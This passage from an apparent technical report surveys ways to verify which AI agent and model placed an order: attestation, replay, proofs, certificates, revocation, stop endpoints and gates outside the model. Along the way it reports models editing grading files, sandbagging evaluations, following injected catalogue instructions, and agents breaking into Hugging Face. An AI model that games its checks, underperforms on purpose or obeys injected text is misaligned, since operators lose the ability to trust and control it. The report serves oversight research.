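- **The replay runs the declared model.** If the verifier has to send the prompt back to the same host, it depends on the host's honesty again.
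- **Nothing changes.** The result applies to the period that the verifier sampled. The host could replace the model the next day.
- **The declared model repeats itself.** If an honest model passes each comparison 98% of the time, it passes 100 in a row only 13% of the time.
- **The comparison suits the task.** "Order 10000 bolts" and "Order 90000 bolts" differ in one of 17 characters and score 0.94. That passes the cut-off of 0.10 that Zhou suggests for prose, so a verifier should require the quantity, product and payee to match exactly.

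The fifth assumption is the hardest to meet with public services. A verifier can tolerate a few failures, but this raises the limit. With two failures in 100 replays, the limit is about 6% instead of 3%.

Replay also checks only one step in a chain. If the purchasing agent relies on another agent's summary of the market, a successful replay shows that the purchasing agent's model processed that summary, but not which model wrote it. Zhou proves that one unverifiable agent in a chain leaves every later result without a verified origin, even if all the later agents pass their own checks.

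### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a computation ran correctly without revealing its private inputs, and the checker doesn't have to repeat the computation. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BAID, a system that uses such proofs. The agent's program serves as its identity, and a public blockchain stores hashes of the program and its settings. Before the agent acts, BAID proves that the owner's face matches a stored template and that the settings match the blockchain record. It then proves each turn of the agent's work, and each new proof also covers the previous one, so nobody can reorder or drop a turn.

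BAID's proof covers the agent's program but not the remote model. For the model's replies, BAID proves only that the text came over a TLS connection from a named server, such as OpenAI's, so a host that swaps models behind that server still passes the check. Zhou describes BAID as proving a full run of the model in about 120 seconds, but Lin and colleagues' design and timings are for the agent's program.

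On a laptop-class Apple M1 computer, each turn took about 38–40 seconds to prove. Checking the proof took 43 milliseconds after the first turn and 93 after the third, and the proof grew from 737 to 1,236 kilobytes. If the proving time per turn stayed constant, proving a 20-turn purchasing task would take about 13 minutes. That might be acceptable for a large contract, but it is too slow for routine orders.

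The host could answer the supplier's question more directly by proving the model's own computation. It would publish a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and prove for each answer that those weights produced it. The IETF's inference-chain draft defines where such a proof would go but doesn't provide one. Zhou estimates that a proof for a large language model has to cover about 10 billion elementary constraints, while a proof comparing two 1,000-character answers has to cover about 19,000.

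Zhou built the smaller proof, which convinces a chosen auditor that two answers match without showing either one. It takes 174 milliseconds to create and 1.3 milliseconds to check. The manufacturer could use it to keep its prompts private during a replay. The auditor still has to trust whoever ran the replay, because the proof doesn't show which model wrote the second answer.

### Comparing the methods

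| Method | Whom the supplier must trust | Cost | What escapes it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested virtual machine and GPU | The chip makers, whoever holds the server, and the code that checks the weights | About 1–3% of speed with good settings | Reports signed with stolen keys, and changes after loading | Measured performance, and published attacks |
| Action record tied to a hardware quote | The same parties, and whoever maintains the log software | One quote per recorded action | A model that the host never measured | Sokolov's test on an imitation TPM, and TRACE's preview |
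| Similarity tests | Whoever supplies the trusted copy | A batch of model calls | Rare or small differences, and hosts that recognise tests | Zhou's nine models and three altered ones |
| Replay | Whoever keeps the records and reruns the model | One extra model call per replay | Up to about 3% of cases after 100 passes, and any difference the comparison tolerates | A derivation, with tests on small models |
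| Proof of the agent's program | The proof system and the named server's operator | About 40 seconds per turn | A model swap behind the server | BAID's prototype |
| Proof of the model's computation | The proof system and whoever published the commitment | Very high for large models | A commitment to the wrong weights | Specified in a draft |

Open-weight models are much easier to check than closed ones because anyone can compute the reference hash, keep a trusted copy and replay orders on it without the host's help. For a closed model, the developer has to say which hash belongs to the tested version or give the verifier access to a genuine copy. If the developer also hosts the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, the supplier depends on the same company for both the model and the reference to check it against.

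## Can a credential vouch for how an agent will behave?

Suppose the manufacturer, the model's host and its developer all cooperate, and the supplier can confirm that the approved model wrote an order under the approved prompt. The supplier still can't tell whether the next order will be sensible, because an agent's actions depend on more than its configuration:

action = f(weights, system prompt, tools, everything the model has read since, random choices)

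A credential issued in March can specify an agent's weights, prompt and tool list, but not the catalogue pages and messages the agent will read in June, because nobody has written them yet. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Knowing exactly which agents were running would not have let anyone predict the break-in.

Randomness in the model's output adds a smaller difficulty. Sokolov points out that a hardware quote can tie an order to a machine's state, but a third party can't rerun the model on the same input and expect the same order. To make the order reproducible, the quote would also have to cover the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. Even then, it would only help to explain a past order.

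Otsuka and colleagues define an AI's identity as a continuing relationship between what the agent is declared to be and what observers see it do. Under that definition, no certificate can settle an agent's identity at issuance.

Although every program's actions depend on its inputs, engineers can read a conventional program's order limit in its code, so a hash of that program supports a claim about its behaviour. A hash of a large language model's weights supports much weaker claims about the model's behaviour, because no established method derives such a limit from the weights.

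### Testing once and recognising the agent later

An auditor could test one configuration thoroughly, and a credential could then let everyone else recognise it. Matter's certification declaration works like this for door locks. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split the claim that a system has passed a test into two parts: a particular configuration passed, and the system in use today is that configuration. They call the claim "unbound" if nobody can establish the second part. It may be true of some system, but later users can't tell which one.

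Ristea and Mavroudis examined whether a host's metadata could identify the configuration that served a request. Some OpenAI responses include a field meant for this, called system_fingerprint. From March to May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these values for six model names, always with the same prompt, settings and account. The most stable name, a pinned version of GPT-4o from May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of responses. The alias gpt-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints.

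The field therefore can't be used to recognise a tested system, and OpenAI's documentation now marks it as deprecated. A change of server or software could alter the fingerprint without changing the answers, so the result doesn't show that the pinned model behaved in 37 different ways. Ristea and Mavroudis think attestation inside the host's infrastructure could identify the configuration properly, if the host takes part.

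Choosing the tests would still be a problem. By the formula for replayed orders, an agent that passes all 1,000 test orders picked at random from ordinary business fails on at most about 0.3% of similar orders, at 95% confidence. That bound doesn't cover orders from a dishonest supplier's catalogue, because the supplier can keep rewriting the hidden instruction until one version works. In the Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment, checking the configuration did nothing to stop such instructions.

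### Certifying a property instead of a hash

Designers of attestation for PCs faced the same gap more than twenty years ago. A hash could show which operating system a machine had started, but the other party usually wanted to know whether the machine would protect its data. In 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble's *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* proposed that machines instead attest to properties, which describe aspects of their behaviour, such as keeping programs strictly separate from one another.

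The objections to reporting a machine's exact configuration were partly commercial. No verifier can analyse every operating system at every patch level, so verifiers would probably accept a few mainstream configurations and shut out alternatives such as Linux. Reporting the exact configuration also helps attackers, and an update can lock owners out of data that they tied to the old configuration.

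Chen, Landfermann and colleagues (2006), in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, turned the idea into a working protocol for the TPM:

1. A certification agency examines a configuration and signs a certificate that it has a given property. The agency can then go offline.
2. The machine downloads the certificate, and its TPM measures the configuration it is running.
3. The machine proves that its configuration matches a valid certificate, without revealing which configuration it is.
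4. The verifier checks that the configuration is not on a list of revoked ones, again without learning which it is.

The researchers proved the protocol secure under standard cryptographic assumptions, but the proof doesn't cover the agency's judgement, which is the hard part. Chen and colleagues note that the number of configurations grows exponentially with patches, compiler options and software versions, so the agency takes on most of the work that the verifier couldn't manage. Sadeghi and Stüble concede that determining a configuration's properties is difficult in practice, "if not impossible". Attestation systems in use today, such as Keylime, still rely mainly on hashes and signatures.

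Researchers have recently revived the approach for AI. *PAL*M* (2026) describes property attestation for large generative models, with a prototype on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. Its protocol, which the researchers checked with an automated prover, lets a verifier confirm that a model or dataset came from an approved combination of processor and GPU. This is good evidence of where a model came from. To certify that the purchasing agent won't overspend, somebody would still have to establish that fact.

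### Reporting the path a program took

Attestation at startup can't show that an attacker later corrupted a program's memory so that its own instructions run in the wrong order. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, introduced control-flow attestation to catch this. It treats a program as a set of code blocks joined by branches, and a protected component updates a running hash at every branch:

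Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ)

Nᵢ identifies the block the program is leaving, and the chain starts from zero. The calculation resembles the one a TPM uses for the boot, but it records the route the program actually takes. The verifier works out every legitimate route in advance and stores the hash that each should produce. It then sends a nonce, and the device runs the program and returns the final hash and the nonce under one signature. C-FLAT measures each loop separately, because otherwise every different number of repetitions would give a different hash.

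A hijacked program produces a hash that the verifier has never seen. The method can also expose an attacker who changes a stored value from "not logged in" to "logged in", because the program then produces the hash for the privileged execution path. It can't expose an attacker who only changes which data the program handles. If a program normally reads a file and sends it over the network, an attacker can point it at a secret key, and it will send the key along the same execution path, so the hash doesn't change.

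Abera and colleagues built C-FLAT on a Raspberry Pi and tested it on the control program of a syringe pump, which has only about 13,000 instructions. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024) explain why the technique has not spread far beyond such devices. The verifier must work out which route through the program produced a single hash, and the number of possible routes grows rapidly with program size. Later designs send a complete log, which takes a lot of storage and bandwidth. Many designs also need custom hardware.

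Few researchers have built the verifier. Ammar and colleagues found no work that had demonstrated the promised detection of complex attacks from the logs. A related technique, control-flow integrity, blocks illegitimate jumps on the device without sending reports. It is easier to deploy, and Intel and Arm have added support for it to their processors.

The bolt supplier would learn little about an agent from control-flow attestation. The harness takes the same path through its code for 10,000 bolts as for 100,000, and the model does much the same arithmetic whatever the text means. Prompt injection resembles the attack that C-FLAT does not cover, because the attacker changes the data but not the path.

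### Evaluations inside protected hardware

Three newer proposals deal with AI directly. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, make the "test once, recognise later" approach verifiable with a TEE:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a dataset.
2. The TEE starts from a published image and attests to it. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted tests, so neither sees the other's files.
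3. The TEE runs the tests and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the dataset to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When the model later serves users, a TEE loads it only if its hash matches the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the score.

A supplier that trusts the hardware vendor can check the last statement to confirm that the reply came from the model that earned the score. The statement could also help a regulator or court investigate a bad reply.

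The prototype ran a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. Most of the difference comes from running without a GPU, which newer protected GPUs would make unnecessary.

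A more lasting problem is that the compressed model scored lower than the uncompressed one, answering 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test compared with 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to compression and a shorter context. Their design lets a developer audit a compressed model and present the result as a valid approximation of the full model's, so a user would need to know how close the two are.

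The benchmarks also question a bare model, without purchasing tools or a hostile catalogue, so the score is weak evidence of how the manufacturer's agent will behave. An auditor could run more realistic tests in the same way. But Schnabl and colleagues note that some models deliberately underperform during evaluations, and a TEE would still sign the misleading score.

### Behaviour certificates

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "behaviour certificate" for a list of permissions that software loads alongside an agent. The name suggests a direct answer to the supplier's question, but the list states which tools, files and commands the agent may use. Code around the agent checks each request against it. The agent's developer can issue the certificate, or a company can inspect the agent and sign one itself.

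For the purchasing agent, a certificate could allow searches and orders but forbid email. If hidden text then led the model to try to send confidential prices by email, the code would block the email. The certificate provides protection, but it can't be used to predict what the model will attempt.

A2AS also lets operators write rules into the model's context, such as asking a person to confirm a new bank account. These rules work only if the model follows them, so they are weaker than the permission checks. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret such rules differently and that a badly written certificate can create a false sense of security. They describe how A2AS would handle three kinds of attack but report no tests of it, so its effect on real attacks is unknown.

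### A proof for each action

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that before each action, an agent must supply a short cryptographic proof that the action meets a written policy. The receiving system would check the proof and refuse the action if the check fails.

The policy has to be a precise logical statement, which a compiler turns into arithmetic. Zero stands for true and any positive number for false. The main rules are:

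- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)²
- "P and Q" becomes P + Q
- "P or Q" becomes P × Q
- a limit on a number becomes 0 if the number respects it and 1 if not

Since no value is ever negative, a sum is zero only if both parts are zero, and a product is zero only if at least one part is. Suppose the manufacturer allows at most 10,000 bolts per order and has approved payees number 7 and 9. The policy becomes

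(quantity check) + (payee − 7)² × (payee − 9)²

| Order | Quantity check | Payee check | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bolts, payee 9 | 0 | 2² × 0² = 0 | 0 | Accepted |
| 100,000 bolts, payee 9 | 1 | 2² × 0² = 0 | 1 | Refused |
| 10,000 bolts, payee 12 | 0 | 5² × 3² = 225 | 225 | Refused |

The agent, or a program working for it, proves that the total is zero. The certificate also identifies the policy, the compiler version, the action and the key for checking the proof.

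In this example the supplier could do the sums itself, so the proof adds nothing. It becomes useful when the policy involves information the supplier shouldn't see, such as the manufacturer's remaining budget. The policy must then also check that the budget figure comes from a genuine source, for example by requiring the finance department's signature. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could satisfy the policy with an invented figure.

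Gabbay proves that the arithmetic matches the logic and sketches the interface for agents, but he has not built an agent that uses it or measured the resources the proofs require. He states that a valid proof doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the compiler had no bugs.

| Approach | What a successful check shows | What its designers built or measured | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
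| Property-based attestation | An agency certified this configuration as having the property | A protocol with a security proof | The certification agency |
| Control-flow attestation | The program took a permitted route | A prototype on a syringe pump program | The verifier, from the program's code |
| Attested evaluation | The model with this hash got this score | A prototype with three benchmarks | The auditor and a regulator |
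| A2AS behaviour certificate | The requested tool or file is on the list | A framework, with no reported tests | The agent's developer or the company using it |
| Proof for each action | This action meets the written policy | The mathematics and an outline for agents | The policy's author or the system's operator |

### Checks outside the model

Permission lists and proofs for single actions don't depend on predicting behaviour, because they check the model's output before it takes effect. A rule that blocks orders above 10,000 bolts works the same way whether the model was misled, badly trained or unlucky. It holds even for untested inputs, provided that every order passes through the check. Neelou and colleagues list other systems built on this idea, including Progent, which applies written policies each time an agent calls a tool, much like the fixed rules in the Agent Trust Infrastructure.

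Such checks miss harm that the rules permit. The agent could buy overpriced bolts from an approved supplier, or split a large order into several small ones. The factory could also run out of bolts if the agent fails to order them, because a rule can only block an order, not place one. Rules are also hard to write for free text, such as a misleading reply to a supplier's complaint. Tighter rules catch more of these cases but also stop more legitimate work, making the agent less useful.

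A credential could still give the supplier evidence about these limits. The program that enforces the rules is ordinary software and rarely changes, so a TPM or TEE can measure it together with the rules it applies. Chen and colleagues described a similar arrangement in 2006, in which a machine attests to both SELinux, a part of Linux that restricts what programs may do, and the policy that SELinux enforces. The supplier would learn that no order above 10,000 bolts can leave the manufacturer's gateway, even if the supplier knows nothing about the model behind the gateway. To rely on that, the supplier would need to know the rules and refuse orders that arrive by any other route.

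## Does a changed agent keep its identity, and when must it be certified again?

A manufacturer may use the same purchasing agent for years while replacing its model, rewriting its prompt and moving it to another server. Its supplier needs a name for the agent that stays the same, to connect this month's orders with last year's. The supplier also needs something that changes when the agent does, so it can tell whether the agent it approved in March is still the one placing orders.

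*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines an agent by its lasting parts, which are its stored identity, its memory, and its own code, prompts and tools. An operator can replace the model or the server without creating a new agent, as long as someone with authority approves the change and the records show an unbroken history. Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent to another host, from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and to another chat service, and it kept its memory and task records. They don't claim that it behaved the same way afterwards, so this continuity is little help to a supplier that relies on the March tests.

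### Three ways to name a changing agent

- **Permanent name**: the agent keeps one name, and its certificate doesn't show what has changed.
- **Versioned certificates**: the agent keeps one name, but each new configuration needs a new certificate that identifies it.
- **New name for each model**: replacing the model ends the old identity and starts another.

Most workload identity systems provide a permanent name. Versioned certificates have a precedent in DICE, where a device's long-term key survives a firmware update but its attestation key changes with the code. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for agents. The agent has a permanent internet domain, such as purchasing.manufacturer.example, with an ordinary web certificate. Every change to its code or configuration requires a new version number and a new certificate, separate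 from the web certificate, for a name such as ans://v1.1.0.purchasing.manufacturer.example. A public log records each version and links it to the previous one, and any edit to the log can be detected.

A DICE chip computes its new key automatically, whereas ANS relies on the operator to declare a change. Courtney and colleagues give the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then updates its model without declaring it. Their log would prove which version the supplier had declared, and when, but would not reveal the update. They leave evidence from TEEs to future work.

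| | Permanent name | Versioned certificates | New name for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | One history, but no record of which configuration placed an order | One history, with the declared configuration for each order | The model behind each order is clear, but an auditor has to link the names |
| Revocation | Blocks the whole agent | Can block one faulty version | Blocks one model's name |
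| Reputation | A new model inherits the old one's record | The supplier can keep a record for the agent and one for each version | Every new model starts with no record |
| Workload | Lowest | A new certificate after each change | A new certificate, and new permissions at every supplier, after each new model |

Versioned certificates are the best general choice, but it matters how old versions are retired. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* describes a working service in which any version change revokes the previous certificate. The ANS draft, whose first author works at GoDaddy, lets old and new versions run side by side and sets no deadline for retiring the old one. That makes upgrades smoother, but a supplier could keep accepting orders from a version the manufacturer meant to replace.

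Frequent new names also weaken reputation. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an operator who can either trade honestly or cheat once and start again. In simplified form, cheating pays if

gain from cheating > value of the current name − value of a new name + cost of switching

Suppose an agent's current name will bring in $50,000 of future profit, a new name would bring in $30,000, and switching costs $1,000. Cheating under the current name and then switching is profitable if the cheating yields more than $21,000. If suppliers refused to deal with new names, that threshold would be $50,000. A rule that renames every agent after a model update would make new names look normal and so lower the threshold. A deposit that the operator loses after misconduct would raise the threshold, but it would also make honest trading more expensive.

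The model best fits agents with no identifiable owner, because a supplier can sue the manufacturer when it is known. Registries that let anybody create an identity already have this problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a registry standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, and found that most registered identities were placeholders and that fake identities were widely used to manipulate reputation scores.

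A permanent name has the opposite weakness, because a new model inherits the old one's good reputation. A name should also stop being valid when control passes to somebody else. ANS therefore revokes the earlier registration if a different operator registers a version under the same domain.

### Restoring the old prompt may not restore the old agent

If a new prompt causes trouble, the manufacturer may go back to the March prompt, and a hash of the configuration will match the March certificate again. But the agent may have stored new memories in the meantime. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested this case with GPT-4.1 mini. The original instructions called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited ones called for quick, decisive answers. The agent then stored memories of users who rewarded speed. Finally, Tallam restored the original instructions and kept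 the memories.

A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the quick, decisive style. The score was 2.0 with the original instructions, 7.0 with the edited ones and 5.4 after the reversal. The share of the shift that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The evaluation used only five tasks and one family of models, so the exact share means little. But the tasks included handling a suspicious payment and approving a vendor's contract, which are close to a purchasing agent's work. A manufacturer that reverts a prompt should therefore retest the agent with its current memory, or restore the memory from March as well, before relying on the old certificate.

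### How long a change can go unnoticed

If an issuer checks an agent's configuration only when it issues a certificate, a change made just afterwards can go unnoticed for the certificate's whole lifetime, whether that is one hour or 90 days. Shorter lifetimes require more renewals. If N agents each renew halfway through a lifetime of L hours, the issuer must sign 2N/L certificates an hour.

The table applies this to 10,000 agents and shows how many orders a changed agent could place before its certificate expired, assuming 2,000 orders a month.

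| Lifetime | Longest time unnoticed | Orders in that time | Certificates per hour for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 3 | 20,000 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 67 | 833 |
| 30 days | 720 hours | 2,000 | 28 |
| 90 days | 2,160 hours | 6,000 | 9 |
| 365 days | 8,760 hours | 24,300 | 2 |

These lifetimes fall within the ranges that Sharif recommends in the agent certificate profile: 1 to 24 hours for a single-task agent, 7 to 30 days for one that lasts a session, and 90 to 365 days for a persistent one. A purchasing agent is persistent, and Sharif's sample certificate for a procurement agent lasts a year.

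Signing 20,000 certificates an hour, or less than six a second, is a modest load for a server. Checking the agents is harder, because a ten-minute behaviour test at every renewal would require the issuer to run more than 3,300 tests at all times. Comparing hashes at every renewal and running the full tests only after a change is more practical. The hash comparison is essential, because an issuer that checks only the machine and the process will keep renewing a changed agent's one-hour certificate for months.

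Many agents may also change at once. Courtney and colleagues set a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for an ANS registration authority. That is plenty if 10,000 agents each change once a week, or about 60 an hour. But if all of them use the same hosted model and the host updates it, registering the new versions would take ten hours. The suppliers would have to decide whether to accept orders from the old versions in the meantime.

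### Revocation and shared signals

Revocation can end a certificate early if the relying party checks for it. Sharif recommends that suppliers query certificate status through OCSP at every interaction, and that the CA update its answers within 60 seconds of a revocation. ANS allows five minutes. Either limit would make a one-year certificate much safer, but only once somebody has noticed that the agent changed and reported it.

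Shared signals let one service warn others without waiting for a request. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight kinds of notice that cooperating services can send each other, including notices of a revoked session, a changed credential and a new risk level. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the system for agents. A service that receives a warning should reduce the agent's access, for example by ending its session, and must stop relying on any permission that the warning withdraws.

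None of the eight event types is specific to a changed model, prompt or tool list. If the agent's token contained a hash of its configuration, the manufacturer could adapt the event type that reports a changed value in a token. It could also raise the agent's risk level from low to high, but this would not tell the supplier what had changed. The manufacturer also has to notice the change first, so it can't warn its suppliers about a model update that the host never announced.

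The technology is ready for use. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, eight production-ready implementations worked with the final specifications at a 2025 test event. Agreeing on an industry signal for changed agent configurations would be a fairly small addition.

### Repeating the attestation during a connection

An agent may keep a connection to the supplier open all day, so an identity check in the morning is of little use for verifying an order that afternoon. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that lost their assigned identity on the second turn of a conversation, once the system prompt stopped asserting it. They went back to introducing themselves as Claude, even after 15 turns of earlier conversation. An unbroken conversation is therefore poor evidence that the configured agent is still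 the one responding.

Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, propose fresh attestation before any high-impact action. For a large order of bolts, it could work like this:

1. The agent sends an order above a limit that the supplier has set.
2. The supplier replies with a nonce over the open connection.
3. The agent's machine signs a report that covers the nonce, its software, the current model, tools and policies, and a value unique to this connection.
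4. The supplier, or a verifier working for it, compares the report with the approved configuration and then accepts or refuses the order.

The unique value stops an attacker from forwarding a healthy machine's report from another connection. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) notes that repeated checks can't eliminate the risk, because the configuration can change between the report and the action. In this example, that gap shrinks from hours to perhaps a second.

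Jiang and Wang's draft lists requirements but does not define a protocol. It expired in May 2026, although Mihalcea's draft from June includes the same use case. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), also a draft, specifies a way to exchange such reports after a TLS connection has opened. Neither this draft nor Jiang and Wang's removes the difficulty of measuring a hosted model.

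### A stop endpoint that fails closed

Sharif's certificates can contain the address of a stop endpoint. When an authorised person sends the endpoint a signed request with the certificate's serial number, the platform that manages the agent must halt it immediately. The agent can then resume work only with a new certificate.

If the endpoint is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked. Otherwise an attacker who had hijacked an agent could keep it running by cutting off the endpoint. But the rule also lets anyone who can flood the endpoint with traffic stop every agent that depends on it, without stealing a key.

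Ordinary faults would have the same effect. ANS sets a target of 99.9% availability for its registration authority, and an endpoint that just met that target would be down for almost nine hours a year. Sharif asks for high availability but doesn't specify a figure, how often the platform should contact the endpoint, or how many failed attempts count as an outage. Sharif also advises hosting the endpoint on separate infrastructure from the agent. This is sensible because one failure then can't disable both, but a broken link between them would also stop the agent.

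The draft doesn't specify whether an agent may resume when the endpoint comes back. If the ban on reactivation applies, a one-minute fault could leave 10,000 agents needing new certificates, which would take ten hours to issue at 1,000 an hour.

Short-lived certificates handle outages better. If agents renew one-hour certificates every 30 minutes, each has at least 30 minutes left when the issuer fails. A 20-minute outage stops no agents, a 45-minute outage stops about half, and a one-hour outage stops them all. ANS is even more lenient. A caller that can't reach its log relies on the remaining checks and records that it did so. Monitors must distinguish an unreachable agent from one whose records have changed.

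The right response depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can delete a company's data should stop at once. For the purchasing agent, a better rule would be to pause large orders after a few failed attempts, allow small ones for an hour, and resume automatically when the endpoint confirms that nobody has sent a stop request.

### Letting an agent learn within fixed limits

All of these methods treat a change as a reason to check the agent again, which is awkward for an agent that is supposed to learn from its work. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the agent's identity as the hash of a document in which the operator writes down the agent's purpose, its forbidden actions and the most it may ever do. Anyone with the document can recompute the hash at startup. The agent's memory, skills, tool versions and even weights can change without affecting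 the hash.

A gate outside the model checks every action against the document:

1. The model proposes an action.
2. The gate works out the action's effects, such as writing to a protected file or reading a secret, and ignores the label the model gives it.
3. The gate allows the action only if the document permits all of its effects.
4. The gate also checks combinations. It can refuse to let an agent read a secret and then send it over the network, even if it allows each step on its own.

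The agent can tighten its own limits, but only a signed update from the operator can loosen them, and that changes the hash. Qin and colleagues prove that, over n actions,

P(a forbidden effect occurs) ≤ δ_gate(n) + δ_bypass + δ_crypto

The three terms are the chances that the gate misjudges an action, that something gets around the gate, and that somebody breaks the hash or signature. The bound doesn't depend on what the agent learns, provided that the agent can't alter the document, the signatures or the gate's code.

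To test the gate, the researchers gave two open-weight models with 7 billion parameters faulty programs to repair and repeatedly told them that their repairs were failing. Without the gate, one model tried to edit the grading file in 27% of runs and the other in 31%, and each did so in all 12 runs on its hardest task. With the gate, no such edit succeeded. The gate did not make the models more capable, and neither solved its hardest task with or without it.

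The researchers also wrote 32 attacks that disguised forbidden file operations. A gate that checked only names let 75% through, one that worked out the real file path let 25% through, and one that also watched which files the program opened let none through. Even if the 32 attacks had been a random sample, zero failures would rule out only failure rates above about 9%. A capable agent might also find tricks the researchers didn't think of, which would raise δ_gate even though learning doesn't appear in the formula.

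Qin and colleagues acknowledge that no gate can judge every possible action correctly, and they tested theirs only on file operations. A purchasing agent's gate would have to recognise a bad order. Their implementation either allows or forbids each kind of effect, so it would treat an order for 100,000 bolts the same as one for 10,000. Their theory permits graded levels, which could include a quantity limit.

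This approach separates two reasons for certifying an agent again. A supplier that relies only on the agent's limits needs a new certificate when the operator loosens them. A supplier that relies on the March test results needs new tests after a model change, even though the hash stays the same. The supplier can't reliably detect such a change with a short quiz. Qin and colleagues put 24 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and both models answered every question correctly all three times, so the quiz would not have revealed a swap between them.

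### Copies and sub-agents

A private key held in hardware distinguishes an agent from a copy on another machine, even if both have the same name, memory and configuration. Kasselman and colleagues recommend hardware protection but don't require it. Mihalcea adds that a supplier may want proof that the key can't leave the hardware, and that an existing IETF proposal provides this proof only when the CA issues the certificate.

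Even when a key is held in hardware, an intruder on the manufacturer's server can have the TPM sign orders without extracting the key, and the manufacturer can register as many extra machines as it likes. A hardware-held key also doesn't stop anyone from running a copy of the agent under a new key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that swarms of cloned agents could manipulate markets and evade reputation systems.

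Moving an agent can create a copy by accident if the old server comes back online after the new one has taken over. Zhao and Zhao prevent this with a counter. Before the move, the operator stops the old copy and raises the counter from, say, 7 to 8. Cooperating services then refuse any work marked 7. In a test, their system rejected a late reply from an interrupted process. But outside services such as Slack don't check the counter, and a malicious copy with working credentials could ignore it. The manufacturer should therefore also revoke the old server's certificate.

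Sub-agents are deliberate copies, usually with narrower jobs. Under Sharif's profile, a sub-agent gets its own certificate, with a trust level no higher than its parent's, a subset of its parent's capabilities and a lower limit on further delegation. These rules have gaps:

- **Empty lists**: an empty capabilities list means that only the trust level limits the agent. An empty list is also a subset of every list, so a careless check could give a sub-agent more freedom than its parent. Sharif separately forbids this result, so the software has to test for it.
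- **Totals**: the rules limit each sub-agent separately, so sub-agents can together overspend just as copies can, unless the manufacturer's gateway adds up their orders.
- **Missing links**: the supplier should check that nobody has revoked the parent's certificate, but the AgentIdentity extension has no field that identifies the parent. Sharif reserves an identifier for a separate extension that would record the chain, without defining its format. Until then, the supplier depends on the platform's own records to find out which sub-agents to refuse when the manufacturer revokes the parent.

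## Who would vouch for an agent, and who would check?

The maker of a network switch can sign for the whole product because it chose the parts and loaded the software. Nobody can do that for the purchasing agent, because five parties each know only part of it at first hand and have to take the rest on trust.

| Party | What it can certify from its own knowledge | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
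| Model developer | Which weights belong to a version, and which tests that version passed | Who uses the model, and with what prompt and tools |
| Model's host (often the developer) | Which version answered a given call | What the harness does with the answer |
| Harness author | The hash of each release, and what its code does | That the operator runs the release unmodified |
| Operator (the manufacturer) | The system prompt, tool list, spending limits and key | The model behind the host's address, and the code of remote tools |
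| User (the purchasing manager) | That they approved this purchase, up to a stated amount | Almost everything technical |

The manufacturer can certify the most, but it also has the most to gain from a false statement. The supplier can sue if the statement is false, which is some reassurance. A host or harness vendor would risk its reputation with its many customers, but it knows much less about this particular agent.

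Developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's training data, intended use and test results. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, nothing in a card proves that a deployed model is the one it describes. A developer could partly fix this by signing a hash of the model's weights together with the test results.

The user's authority is also hard to certify. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports how Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated existing public infrastructure in November 2026. She rated it strong for checking who approved an action, partial for establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak for proving that a person may represent a company. The means of confirming that an agent may take a specific action was still "to be built". She was assessing government services, but a supplier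 dealing with an unfamiliar company faces the same questions. GLEIF, the foundation behind the Legal Entity Identifier, could help prove that a person may represent a company. Banks use the identifier to identify companies, and GLEIF is developing a digitally signed version.

### One root, or company CAs that recognise each other

The supplier can check these signatures only if it has a public key it trusts for each signer. With a single worldwide root, the supplier could install one key and then verify an agent from a company it had never heard of.

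The drawback is the power of whoever holds the root key. Anyone who stole the key could create credentials for any agent, and a government could order the holder to cut off another country's agents. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, set up a group on agent identity in July 2026. In the group's terms of reference, the ITU states that no single authority can establish or enforce trust across borders.

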